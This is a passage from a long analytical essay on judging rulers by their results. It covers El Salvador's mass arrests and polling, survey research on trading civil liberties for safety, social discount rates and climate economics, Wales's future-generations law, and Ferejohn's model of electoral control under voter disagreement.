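Gallup asks people how safe they feel but not what the government did to make them safe. Such polls don't normally reach prisoners, so the people with most to fear from the police are missing from the sample. A popular crackdown could even raise the score, because Gallup also asks whether people trust the police.

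Freedom House's figures have a different weakness. The civil liberties score is a sum of ratings on many subjects, including religious freedom and freedom of expression, so even jailing tens of thousands of people without trial need not lower it much. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lists El Salvador among the five countries whose scores fell furthest in 2025, but 17 of the 25 points it had lost since the 2019 edition came from political rights. In the 2023 edition, which covers the year when the mass arrests began, its civil liberties score fell only from 33 to 31 out of 60, a penalty Tomas might find absurdly small.

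The index also barely reflects how much safer Salvadorans feel. The 2025 edition of Freedom House's *El Salvador* still described the lack of physical security as "a grave problem". Gallup's *The Global Safety Report* (2024) had already placed the country among the "most safe".

Bukele is also popular in other polls. CID Gallup, a polling firm, put his approval at 94 per cent in October 2026, according to Diario El Mundo's *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población* (2026). In a university poll in June, Salvadorans gave the government an average mark of 7.92 out of 10, as Diario Co Latino reported in *Gobierno de Bukele recibe nota de 7.92 en su séptimo año* (2026). But only 34.2 per cent of respondents in the LPG Datos poll approved "a lot", while 53.9 per cent approved "somewhat". Security accounted for 86.5 per cent of the answers about Bukele's main achievement. Only 3.1 per cent of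 respondents named arbitrary arrests or disrespect for human rights as his main failure, but that figure leaves out people who worry about the arrests but worry more about prices.

### How many people are willing to give up liberties?

The largest study of this question, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), uses about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of its two surveys polled about 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. The other asked 13,352 people in seven countries more detailed questions in March and April 2020.

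Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis for society's health and well-being. The researchers counted anyone who answered 6 or more as willing. At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77 per cent of respondents were willing. The share was 83 per cent in China, about 61 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in Japan.

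Willingness also varied within countries. The poorest quarter by income were 14 percentage points less willing than the richest quarter, and people without a degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. Although the pandemic hit them harder, Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. Alsan and colleagues connect this with a long struggle for equal rights and with having fewer other routes to political power. South Koreans who had fled North Korea during the Korean War, or had a close relative who did, were also more reluctant than other South Koreans.

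Willingness to sacrifice rights fell between March and mid-June 2020, as cases dropped and people worried less about their health. To test whether worry made people more willing, the researchers showed a random half of respondents outside China how the virus could overwhelm hospitals. They estimate that a fairly large rise in health worries, one standard deviation, made people 16 points more willing to sacrifice their own rights. A separate analysis based on local death rates gave an estimate of 10.5 points.

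For some questions, respondents stated how many of every 100 people who would otherwise die a policy would have to save for them to support it. These answers come close to an exchange rate between liberty and security. Among respondents who had not seen the hospital information, the average was 49 for tracking the phones of infected people, 55 for tracking everyone's phones, and 52 for arresting people who left home without permission.

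Alsan and colleagues conclude that many citizens don't treat civil liberties as sacred values, meaning goods that people refuse to compare or trade. They describe each person as having a threshold of danger for each liberty, above which the person will give it up. Someone like Tomas would have a threshold that no danger could reach. The surveys can't show how many such people there are, because a person who said no in 2020 might have said yes in a deadlier crisis. econlife (2020), a blog describing an early version of the study, reports that 5 per cent of Chinese respondents were unwilling to give up liberties in a major crisis, and that the share among Americans was four times as high. Even if only some of those Americans would refuse in any crisis, they could number in the millions.

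### Do liberty and security have a common measure?

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin offered a reason why a citizen might be unable to name an exchange rate. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argued that people have many ultimate aims, some of which conflict, and that no single standard exists for ranking them. Unlike Tomas, he did not conclude that liberty must always come first. He accepted that governments sometimes have to restrict it, but thought that a gain in safety doesn't cancel the loss of liberty. Tomas can rank P and Q without difficulty, whereas someone who follows Berlin may find that neither record is better overall.

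Such a person might think the records are equally good. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described a test for this. Suppose a citizen can't say whether P or Q governed better, and then learns that P also prevented another hundred burglaries. If the two records had been exactly equal, this would put P ahead. If the citizen still can't choose, the judgment doesn't rest on a single scale of value, or at least not on one precise enough to use in a score.

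One reply is that people make these trade-offs all the time. Governments decide how long the police may hold a suspect and how much evidence a court needs to convict. Citizens vote on such policies, and researchers have run experiments on how citizens trade democracy against income. On this view, people's choices show how much of one good they will give up for another, whether or not they can state the rate.

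The reply is strongest against people who claim never to trade liberty for safety. Every court system convicts some innocent people, and only abolishing criminal punishment would prevent this entirely. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Read literally, this is an exchange rate, and it implies that a court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above ten in eleven. Under that standard, almost 8,500 of 93,000 prisoners could still be innocent.

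Tomas can answer that a fair trial that goes wrong is different from no trial. His constraint governs how the state treats a suspect, and he can accept that judges who respect it will make mistakes. But he must still decide how much evidence a fair trial requires, and safety will probably influence his answer. A sensible version of his position therefore sets firm limits on some questions and allows trade-offs on others. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights similarly lets governments suspend some rights in a public emergency, but never the ban on torture.

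Choices are also weaker evidence of people's values than the reply requires. A parliament that allows two weeks' detention and rejects four has shown roughly what limit it sets on one power in one year, but that limit may change after a terrorist attack. In the pandemic experiment, greater worry about health lowered the number of lives that phone tracking had to save for people to accept it, by 11 for tracking infected people and by 14 for tracking everyone. Alsan and colleagues don't try to separate changes in people's values from changes in how much danger they saw. Someone writing a scoring rule would need to know which had changed, because a new belief about danger wouldn't justify changing the weights.

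### Does popular approval settle the matter?

If citizens can't agree on how much liberty to trade for security, a majority could decide. In El Salvador, 88.1 per cent of people approve of Bukele and 8.7 per cent disapprove, so his supporters can argue that the people who lived through both the gangs and the crackdown have already compared the two.

Their judgment deserves weight, especially on whether life has improved, but an approval rating is a poor way to detect a serious wrong to a small group. If all 93,000 people arrested disapproved of Bukele, and four relatives of each did too, they would make up only about 7 per cent of the population, and approval could still exceed 90 per cent.

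A supporter might reply that the harms of gang rule also fell unequally, and that before the crackdown each citizen could have accepted a small risk of wrongful arrest in return for a much smaller risk of murder. That would be a reasonable trade for people to accept for themselves, but it is less clear that someone who faces little risk of arrest can accept it for a young man in a former gang district. The national figure would be better evidence if approval were equally high among detainees' families and in the places where police made most arrests. In the pandemic surveys, respondents who had not seen the hospital information were about as willing to sacrifice their own rights (72 per cent) as to impose strict limits on other people's (71 per cent), but pandemic restrictions, unlike the arrests, applied to nearly everyone.

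Approval also depends on what people know. Muth suspects that the government's publicity often keeps reports of abuses from reaching Salvadorans, and that many who do hear them are unconvinced. He adds that almost everyone has a story about someone wrongfully arrested, but that many people set such concerns aside because they remember the gangs. If so, better information would change only some minds.

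If political authority must be justifiable to the ruled, as Estlund holds, the remaining supporters would still owe the detainees a justification. An innocent person imprisoned for four years without a trial has a much better objection than someone who merely wants to be king, and higher approval for the president does not weaken that objection.

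## How can a ruler be scored on results that future generations will live with?

People who will be born in 2100 can't protest against a government that is in office today, as a detainee's family in El Salvador can, and they have no say in the rule for scoring it. The people who do have a say disagree about how much the future should count, as Vera and Tomas did over public debt.

The results also arrive too late. Suppose a governor spends $50 billion on sea defences that will prevent $1 trillion of flood damage in 100 years. After eight years in office, the governor has a track record that includes the whole cost but none of the benefit, so any credit has to rest on a forecast. People in Santa Fe will be able to check Goldman's eclipse in 2130, but people will only ever be able to estimate the damage that the sea defences prevented, long after the governor has died.

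### The Ramsey formula

A scorer who accepts the forecast still has to decide what $1 trillion in 100 years is worth today. Economists use a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future benefits. At a rate of r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t. The best-known formula for r comes from a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

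r = δ + ηg

- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, at which the scorer marks down people's well-being simply because it comes later. This is an ethical choice, although some economists also use δ to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, which is a forecast.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, which is also a forecast.
- η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which also underlies the Treasury's weights for rich and poor households. If our descendants will be richer than we are, a dollar will do less for them, and the scorer marks it down by η times g.

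Economists disagree about what η represents. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) lists several meanings. η can describe how willing people are to shift their own spending between years, or how much they dislike risk, and researchers can estimate both from behaviour. It can also express how strongly society should object to inequality between generations, which is a moral judgment, like the inequality aversion that decided between Governors A and B.

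To apply the formula to the sea defences, suppose g is 1.3 per cent. If δ is 0.1 per cent and η is 1, the discount rate is 1.4 per cent and the present value of the benefit is about $249 billion, almost five times the cost. If δ is 1.5 per cent and η is 2, the rate is 4.1 per cent and the present value is about $18 billion, which is $32 billion less than the cost. The choice of δ and η therefore determines whether the governor is scored as having made a very good investment or wasted money.

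The verdict on the defences changes at a discount rate of about 3.04 per cent, and the rate exceeds that only if δ and η are both high. Suppose Vera and Tomas keep the η they used for Governors A and B, 1 for Vera and 2 for Tomas. Vera has a δ of 1.5 per cent, and Tomas, who thinks a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant, has a δ of 0.1 per cent. Vera's discount rate is then 2.8 per cent and Tomas's is 2.7 per cent. The defences are worth $63 billion to Vera and $70 billion to Tomas, so both approve of them, Vera because her η is low and Tomas because his δ is low.

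Tomas's dislike of inequality raises his discount rate. At 1.3 per cent growth, people in 100 years will consume 3.6 times as much as people today, so he is reluctant to take money from the poorer generation to help the richer one. If he expected consumption to shrink, the same dislike would make him value the future more. A lower growth forecast alone could make someone with the 4.1 per cent rate change sides, since growth of 0.5 per cent would reduce the rate to 2.5 per cent and make the defences worth $85 billion.

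Uncertainty about growth is another reason to lower the discount rate, because extra wealth is most useful if the future turns out badly. In a simple version that Drupp and colleagues set out, the scorer subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ² from the rate, where σ² is the variance of growth. If growth has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and η is 2, the rate falls by less than 0.3 percentage points. The possibility of rare disasters can justify a larger reduction.

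### Stern and Nordhaus

Both sets of numbers come from a dispute over climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern led a 2006 review for the British government that called for deep and early cuts in emissions. Stern saw no ethical reason to value people's well-being less because they live later. The review set δ at 0.1 per cent only because humanity might go extinct, and that rate implies a chance of almost one in ten that it will do so within a century. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, this gave a central discount rate of 1.4 per cent.

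Yale economist William Nordhaus objected that this was far below the return people could earn on other investments. He chose δ and η so that his model of the economy and climate would match actual returns, and favoured a carbon tax that started low and rose over time. Drupp and colleagues give his long-term rate as 4.5 per cent, but it is 4.1 per cent in the example because the example uses Stern's lower growth figure.

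A defender of the higher rate can argue that future generations would be better off if the governor invested the $50 billion instead of building the sea defences. At 4.1 per cent above inflation, the money would grow to about $2.8 trillion in 100 years, enough to pay for the flood damage and leave $1.8 trillion over. This argument works if the money really is invested and every government for a century leaves it alone. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the argument that Governor A's successor could redistribute the gains from growth, because the people whose homes flood will receive only what earlier governments actually saved. Market returns also reflect what living people choose for themselves, which may be a poor guide to what they owe to others.

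Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, accepted Stern's near-zero δ but thought that his η of 1 would make the present generation sacrifice too much. In a simple economy where investments return 4 per cent and nothing else causes growth, Stern's values imply that people should save 97.5 per cent of their income. An η of 2 would roughly halve that share. One can therefore reject a low discount rate without thinking that future people matter less.

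### How far do the experts agree?

Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and received 185 sets of numerical answers in 2014. The experts gave their own values for each part of the Ramsey formula and, separately, the rate they would recommend for public projects that affect later generations. The recommendations ran from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent. But more than three-quarters of the experts found 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

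The experts agreed less on the ethics. The most common value of δ was zero, and 38 per cent of the experts chose 0.1 per cent or less, but the average was 1.1 per cent and the highest was 8 per cent. Most thought both justice towards future generations and forecast market returns should influence the rate. The researchers estimate that an expert who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice.

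Most of the experts did not follow the Ramsey formula. When the researchers put each expert's own values into it, the average rate was about 3.5 per cent, but the experts recommended 2.3 per cent on average. The sea defences would be worth about $33 billion at the first rate and $106 billion at the second. The reasons experts gave for departing from the formula included uncertainty and the growing scarcity of natural goods.

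Philosophers gave a similar answer. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support among philosophers for a discount rate of 2 per cent. When the researchers put the philosophers' views into an updated version of Nordhaus's model, it supported climate policies in line with United Nations targets. The sample was only 29 philosophers with expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. The philosophers also disagreed about the ethics. One thought it acceptable, and sometimes required, to give more weight to people nearer and dearer to us.

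An agreed range of rates may be enough to judge this governor. The benefit is worth $370 billion at 1 per cent and $52 billion at 3 per cent, so everyone who uses a rate in that range will approve of spending $50 billion. But if the defences had cost $100 billion, people using different rates within the range could have reached different verdicts. Even if citizens like Vera and Tomas compromised on 2 per cent, they could still disagree about why the future matters, and they might disagree again about the rate for a project with different growth forecasts.

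### The rates governments use

British governments have changed their discount rate repeatedly. The technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* trace the current rules back to 1967, when the Treasury set a rate of 8 per cent for investment by state-owned industries. It raised the rate to 10 per cent in 1969, partly because of private companies' rates and partly because money was tight after the pound's devaluation, and neither reason concerned how much future people matter.

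Until this year, HM Treasury's main discount rate was 3.5 per cent, falling to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reports that the Treasury announced a cut in September 2026 as part of its plans to boost investment. The government confirmed a main rate of 3 per cent in the Budget. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will reconsider the rate every five years.

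Freeman and Groom combined their recommended η of 1.25 with a δ of 0.5 per cent and growth of 1.5 per cent, then subtracted half a percentage point for the risk of rare economic disasters. This gave a discount rate of 1.875 per cent. After comparing it with bond yields, surveys and foreign practice, they settled on 2 per cent and added 1 point because most public projects pay off best when the country is doing well. They recommended lowering the resulting 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent from year 31 and 2.25 per cent from year 76.

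In the United States, the 2023 version of Circular A-4 replaced discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent with a default of 2 per cent, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a network of researchers who monitor federal environmental data. OMB later rescinded that version and restored the 2003 guidance, which uses the old rates but lets agencies test a lower one when a rule affects later generations.

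| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Present value of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern's values | $249 billion |
| 2% | Median recommendation in Drupp and colleagues' survey | $138 billion |
| 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25% | Freeman and Groom's recommendation for Britain | $78 billion |
| 3% | Lower US rate | $52 billion |
| 3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5% | British schedule before the 2026 change | $51 billion |
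| 4.1% | Nordhaus's δ and η, with growth of 1.3% | $18 billion |
| 7% | Higher US rate | $1.2 billion |
| 10% | British rate for state industries in 1969 | $0.07 billion |

If the defences had cost $60 billion, the governor would have been right to refuse to build them in 2025 under the old British schedule, but wrong under Freeman and Groom's. Part of the difference is factual, because the old growth figure of 2 per cent was an average for 1949 to 1999, which Freeman and Groom thought out of date. But they kept δ at 0.5 per cent while acknowledging that some ethical views require zero. The *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* by CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, urged the Treasury to choose zero.

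British analysts used to repeat their calculations for very long-term projects with δ at zero. The summary of the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* recommends dropping this test and publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. Citizens with different values of δ could then do their own sums, but this would not produce a single score for the governor.

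How a project is classified can matter even more than the main discount rate. For projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as pandemic preparations, Freeman and Groom recommend a rate that starts at 1.5 per cent and eventually falls to 0.75 per cent. If the sea defences qualified for this rate, their benefit would be worth about $339 billion instead of $78 billion.

### What can be measured now?

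Instead of forecasting benefits a century away, a scorer could measure what a ruler leaves behind. Comprehensive wealth is the total value of everything a country can use to support people's well-being in future. It includes produced capital such as roads and machines, human capital such as skills and health, and natural capital such as forests, soils and fisheries. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the amounts of each kind, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their values per unit, then:

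comprehensive wealth = p₁K₁ + p₂K₂ + …

Each p is a shadow price, an estimate of how much one more unit of an asset would add to the well-being of present and future people. If the prices are right, a small change in a country's assets makes present and future people better off overall exactly when it raises this total. A governor's effect on the future could then appear in the accounts within a few years. The sea defences, for example, would count as an asset as soon as builders finished them.

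The total allows one kind of capital to make up for another. Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth* (2012), studied the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela. In all except Venezuela, gains in human capital were large enough to maintain comprehensive wealth despite heavy losses of natural resources. This will reassure people who think that schools can compensate for lost forests, a position economists call weak sustainability. It will not reassure supporters of strong sustainability, who treat certain ecosystems as irreplaceable, much as Tomas treats the right to a trial.

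Shadow prices can reflect how hard a natural asset is to replace, even when it is partly replaceable. As wetlands become scarce, the price of each remaining hectare should rise, so that making up for its loss takes more and more new roads. But many natural assets have no market price, and statisticians who undervalue them will make a ruler who destroys them look good. Freeman and Groom accept that some natural goods have no substitute and suggest treating them separately. One option is to set a target for biodiversity and use the cost of meeting it as the price. Politicians would then have to choose the target, and citizens could disagree about that too.

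The discount rate also affects shadow prices. A forest that provides $1 million of benefits a year for ever is worth about $71 million at 1.4 per cent and $24 million at 4.1 per cent. If a governor cleared it for a factory worth $50 million, comprehensive wealth would fall at the lower rate and rise at the higher one. Measuring wealth therefore solves much of the problem of delay, but people who disagreed about the sea defences will still disagree about how much the forest is worth.

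Public debt is easier to measure, and voters already hear a good deal about it. But a scorer who looks only at debt ignores what the government buys, so the governor who borrowed $50 billion for sea defences would get the same mark as one who borrowed it for a year of tax cuts. A ruler could also improve the score by not repairing school roofs. Subtracting the value of public assets from the debt would correct this, but the scorer would again have to decide which assets can replace which. Future citizens will also inherit many of the government bonds, so they will owe some of the debt to one another.

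Greenhouse gas emissions have the advantage of being measurable in tonnes. Setting a fixed limit on them assumes that no amount of other capital can make up for exceeding it. A scorer who instead puts a price on each tonne accepts that other capital can compensate, and needs a discount rate to calculate the price. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 with 2 per cent and $340 with 1.5 per cent. A governor who prevented 100 million tonnes would get credit for $12 billion at the highest rate and $34 billion at the lowest.

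### The Welsh experiment

Wales has tried to make its public bodies answer for long-term results. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals, including a prosperous, a resilient and a more equal Wales. Public bodies must set objectives that contribute to all seven, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and represents people not yet born. The Welsh government published 46 national indicators in 2016 and now has 50, including healthy life expectancy, soil condition, the number of Welsh speakers, and greenhouse gas emissions both inside Wales and from producing the goods it imports.

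The indicators make it harder for a government to hide a decline in something that later generations will need, but they don't produce a score. The Act gives them no weights, and the Welsh government says that they describe the condition of the country and are not meant to measure the performance of any single organisation. This limit is sensible because Welsh ministers don't control most taxes and benefits, and an indicator such as healthy life expectancy reflects decades of decisions by many governments.

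The seven goals can also conflict. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a new stretch of motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. After a long public inquiry, a planning inspector had recommended building it, but the commissioner had opposed it. Drakeford decided that the government couldn't afford the road, and added that he gave more weight than the inspector did to the environmental harm. The Act required both prosperity and resilience, but Drakeford had to decide how much weight to give each.

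Reviewers of Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 have found more change in how public bodies plan than in what they achieve. The Auditor General for Wales reported in *So, what's different?* (2020) that public bodies were applying the Act but needed to do so more consistently. In 2021 a committee of the Welsh parliament identified short-term funding as one obstacle to applying it. In *No time to lose* (2025), the Auditor General concluded that the Act was influencing public bodies but had not produced the system-wide change its supporters intended.

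The commissioner, Derek Walker, also reported in 2025 and asked for protected budgets for prevention. Managers have good reason to neglect prevention as long as others judge them on short-term results. If a health board moves money from hospitals to preventing diabetes, waiting times may get worse within a year, while most of the benefit will appear in later managers' records.

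## What happens to citizens' control of rulers when they judge by different standards?

Elected rulers have reason to work on whatever citizens judge them by, so disagreement about the standard can change how they govern as well as how citizens rank them. If Vera would re-elect a government for faster growth and Tomas would re-elect it for smaller income gaps, the government may need to please only one of them. It may even be able to stay in office while doing very little for either.

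### One voter and one ruler

In *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), the political scientist John Ferejohn assumed that voters ignore campaign promises, because nothing forces a politician to keep them, and judge the government only by what it has delivered. He quotes a Kansas farmer who asked, "But what have you done for me lately?"

The simplest version of the model has one voter, who could also stand for many voters who want exactly the same thing. Each term has four steps.

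1. The voter sets a level of results, K, that the ruler must reach to win re-election.
2. The ruler learns how favourable conditions are. A number θ (theta) represents them, and a higher θ means that effort achieves more.
3. The ruler chooses an amount of effort, a, which is costly to the ruler. The results are a × θ.
4. The voter sees the results, but not the effort or the conditions, and re-elects the ruler if the results are at least K.

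The voter can't tell a lazy ruler in good times from a hard-working one in bad times. The ruler gains nothing by exceeding K, the performance required to stay in office, and so puts in exactly K ÷ θ of effort, where θ is how favorable conditions are. If conditions are so bad that keeping office isn't worth this much effort, the ruler does nothing and accepts defeat.

Suppose that keeping office is worth 180 units of effort to the ruler, and that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the voter demands 90, the ruler needs 90 units of effort when θ is 1 and 180 when θ is 0.5, and gives up when θ is lower. The ruler meets the demand half the time, so results average 45. The ruler would meet a demand of 135 only a quarter of the time, and a demand of 45 three-quarters of the time. Results would average about 34 in both cases, so the voter does best by demanding 90.

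Ferejohn concluded that the voter should set the same target every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023) found an error in this step in their comment on his paper, also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. An easier target in later terms makes office more valuable now, so the ruler will work harder to keep it. The voter should therefore start strict and become more lenient. In one version of the model, where defeated rulers never return, the chance of re-election rises over successive terms from 50 per cent towards 68 per cent.

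The correction changes what the voter should demand, but the threat of dismissal still makes the ruler work. That threat is stronger when office is more valuable and weaker in a two-party system, where a losing party can expect to return to office soon.

### Three voters and an output of 90

Now suppose three voters, Vera, Tomas and Ines, each care only about their own share of what the government produces. Each announces the smallest share that would earn their vote. The ruler decides how much to produce and how to divide it, and needs two votes to stay in office.

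If Vera, Tomas and Ines each demand 30, satisfying everyone would take an output of 90. But the ruler can win by producing 60 and giving 30 each to Vera and Tomas. Ines gets nothing, so she would do better to ask for less. If she lowers her demand to 20, the ruler will satisfy her instead of Tomas, and then Tomas has a reason to lower his demand.

| Change | Vera's demand | Tomas's demand | Ines's demand | Whom the ruler pays | Output |
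|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Vera and Tomas | 60 |
| Ines asks for less | 30 | 30 | 20 | Vera and Ines | 50 |
| Tomas asks for less | 30 | 10 | 20 | Tomas and Ines | 30 |
| Vera asks for less | 5 | 10 | 20 | Vera and Tomas | 15 |
| Ines asks for less again | 5 | 10 | 2 | Vera and Ines | 7 |

Smaller cuts would lead to the same result more slowly. In his proof, Ferejohn looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own, rather than following the bidding round by round. If the ruler must give anything to win over the least demanding majority, a voter outside it can gain by asking for slightly less than its most demanding member. The bidding can therefore stop only when the ruler can win without giving voters anything.

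In Ferejohn's Proposition 6, the only stationary equilibrium, where voters make the same demands every term, is one in which the ruler makes no effort and everyone gets nothing. A voter who then asked for more would achieve nothing, because the ruler could still win with the other two voters.

Vera and Tomas would ignore a challenger who promised them a better deal, such as 30 each. They know that, once in office, the challenger would have the same reasons as the old ruler to give them nothing.

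### One shared index

The three voters can regain control of the ruler by judging total output instead of their own shares. Suppose they agree to re-elect the ruler only if total output reaches 90. The ruler can no longer win by satisfying just two of them, and faces the same choice as with a single voter. Proposition 7 generalizes this result to show that voters who agree to judge by expected total output regain the control that a united electorate would have.

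In sociotropic voting, people judge a government by how the whole country is doing instead of how they are doing themselves. Other researchers had already found a good deal of it, and Ferejohn thought his result might help explain why.

A target for the total sets how much the ruler must produce but not who gets it. The ruler could meet the target by giving all 90 to Vera. The ruler could also try to break up the agreement by offering Vera and Tomas 35 each. Each would get more than an equal share of 90, and the ruler would have to produce only 70. Ferejohn expected politicians to try this, but thought voters would realise that such temptations are not credible. He gives no separate proof of this, and it is the least secure part of the argument.

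Voters also have to choose an index before they can apply it. Ferejohn warned that they "will disagree among themselves as to which is the best one" and did not say how they would settle the disagreement. Vera and Tomas, who ranked Governors A and B in opposite orders, would each want a different index.

In the model, however, voters need only a shared index, and it doesn't have to be neutral between them. Tomas could think an index is badly chosen and still get more from a ruler who has to meet it than from one who can play the voters off against each other. That gives him a practical reason to accept a score he wouldn't have picked, although Vera has the same reason to accept his.

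### Does the result extend to disagreement about values?

Ferejohn's voters all want more output for themselves, and their interests conflict because a unit that goes to Vera can't also go to Tomas. They don't disagree about what good government is. Ferejohn thought it clear, but didn't prove, that similar problems would arise whenever preferences are so diverse that every policy would lose a majority vote to some alternative. Dividing a fixed sum always meets this condition, since any two of the three voters can agree to take the third one's share.

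Some disagreements about values have the same structure. Suppose Vera cares only about growth, Tomas only about civil liberties and Ines only about future generations, and work on one cause does nothing for the other two. The arithmetic is then the same, so the ruler can neglect one cause, and whoever supports it has a reason to settle for less.

Most citizens are not so single-minded, and many disputes are harder for a ruler to exploit. If people disagree only about how long the police may hold a suspect, and everyone prefers limits closer to their own ideal, the middle voter's preferred limit will beat any other in a majority vote, so Ferejohn's condition fails. But when voters must settle several such questions together, usually no policy beats every alternative. A ruler may find it easier to play citizens off against one another when they disagree about growth, liberty and the future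 together.

A voter with firm principles might also refuse to join the bidding. Suppose demands come in whole numbers and Tomas won't go below 30. Vera and Ines can each ask for 29. The ruler will meet their demands because they are lower than Tomas's, and neither needs to go lower because he won't undercut them. They get 58 between them and Tomas gets nothing. His refusal to compromise preserves some control over the ruler, but only for Vera and Ines.

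All politicians in the model have the same abilities and aims, so a bad result doesn't suggest that a challenger would do better. Voters use the record only to motivate the politician in office. People who want to choose rulers by their results hope that the record is also evidence of who governs well.

Punishing a ruler for poor results can conflict with choosing the better candidate. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) describe an argument that forward-looking voters will always choose the candidate they expect to do better, even if this means keeping a ruler they had threatened to dismiss. They point out that the conflict disappears when politicians differ in whether they are tempted to slack, because a poor result then gives voters a reason both to punish the ruler and to prefer someone else. But if politicians also differ in their values, Vera and Tomas may both read the same record correctly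 and still want different people in office.

### What would people accept in exchange for free elections?

How much this matters depends on how far real citizens differ. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) measured this by surveying about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair, and rated both from 0 to 10.

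The societies varied at random in six features: the respondent's own income, the country's average income, income inequality, whether there were free elections, whether there was public health insurance, and whether effort or personal connections mattered more for getting ahead. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's ratings, and then calculate how much extra income would make up, on average, for losing it.

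| Feature lost | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort mattering more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| A more equal society | 2% | 40% | 1% |

The percentages show the extra personal income needed, as a share of the country's average income. The Brazilian and American figures for equality are too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude from the top row that people's incomes would have to roughly triple before they gave up free elections. But incomes in the experiment ranged only from 80 to 125 per cent of the national average, so this conclusion extrapolates far beyond the choices respondents faced.

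The ranking is more reliable than the exact prices. Free elections mattered most in all three countries, which is encouraging for anyone looking for a shared standard. Respondents in different countries disagreed much more about the rest. French respondents valued public health insurance almost as much as elections, and only they clearly cared about equality.

Adserà and colleagues also used the ratings to predict how people would vote between a democracy and a country without free elections. If the two were otherwise identical, about 75 per cent would choose the democracy. In France, support for the democracy would fall to just above half if only the undemocratic country had public health insurance. If that country also rewarded effort over connections, a slight majority of the French would prefer it, but most Brazilians and Americans would still choose the democracy. Most Brazilians would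 choose the undemocratic country only if it were also more equal and had incomes 200 per cent higher.

These averages don't show that about a fifth of people in each country gave free elections a negative weight, usually a small one. Each person's estimate rests on only 14 ratings, so some of these negative weights may simply reflect inconsistent answers.

The experiment also compared free elections with none, a starker choice than most voters face, since rulers often weaken democracy gradually. Adserà and colleagues note that voters have been considerably more tolerant in experiments where they choose between candidates and the violations are smaller. Citizens might agree that abolishing elections is unacceptable but disagree about a ruler who packs a court.

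### What do people want government to put first?

Surveys that ask about people's priorities give a different picture. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026) describes the Democracy Perception Index, a poll of more than 94,000 people in 98 countries. Improving living standards and well-being was the most common answer to a question about democracy's main purpose in 62 per cent of the countries. A fair and peaceful society came first in 18 per cent, freely choosing the government in 10 per cent, and protecting individual rights in 9 per cent.

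This doesn't contradict the experiment, because people can think that elections are meant to make life better and still refuse to sell their vote for a higher income. The figures are also counts of countries, so they don't show how many citizens disagreed with the most common answer in their own country.

American polls show divisions within a country in more detail. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a poll by a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 1,146 adults to name up to five problems for the government to work on. About 71 per cent named an economic problem. Among Democrats, 22 per cent mentioned the environment, compared with 5 per cent of Republicans, and the figures for crime were reversed.

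Gracia and Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, report a larger survey, in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,103 adults whether various issues were a "very big problem" for the country. The table counts people who lean towards a party as its supporters.

| Issue | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Money in politics | 70% | 79% |
| Federal budget deficit | 62% | 66% |
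| Affordability of health care | 60% | 85% |
| Illegal immigration | 60% | 17% |
| Gun violence | 27% | 68% |
| Climate change | 14% | 63% |

Income distribution divides the parties even more. Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 58 percentage points between Democrats' and Republicans' concern about it. A scoring rule that weights equality heavily would therefore please one party much more than the other.

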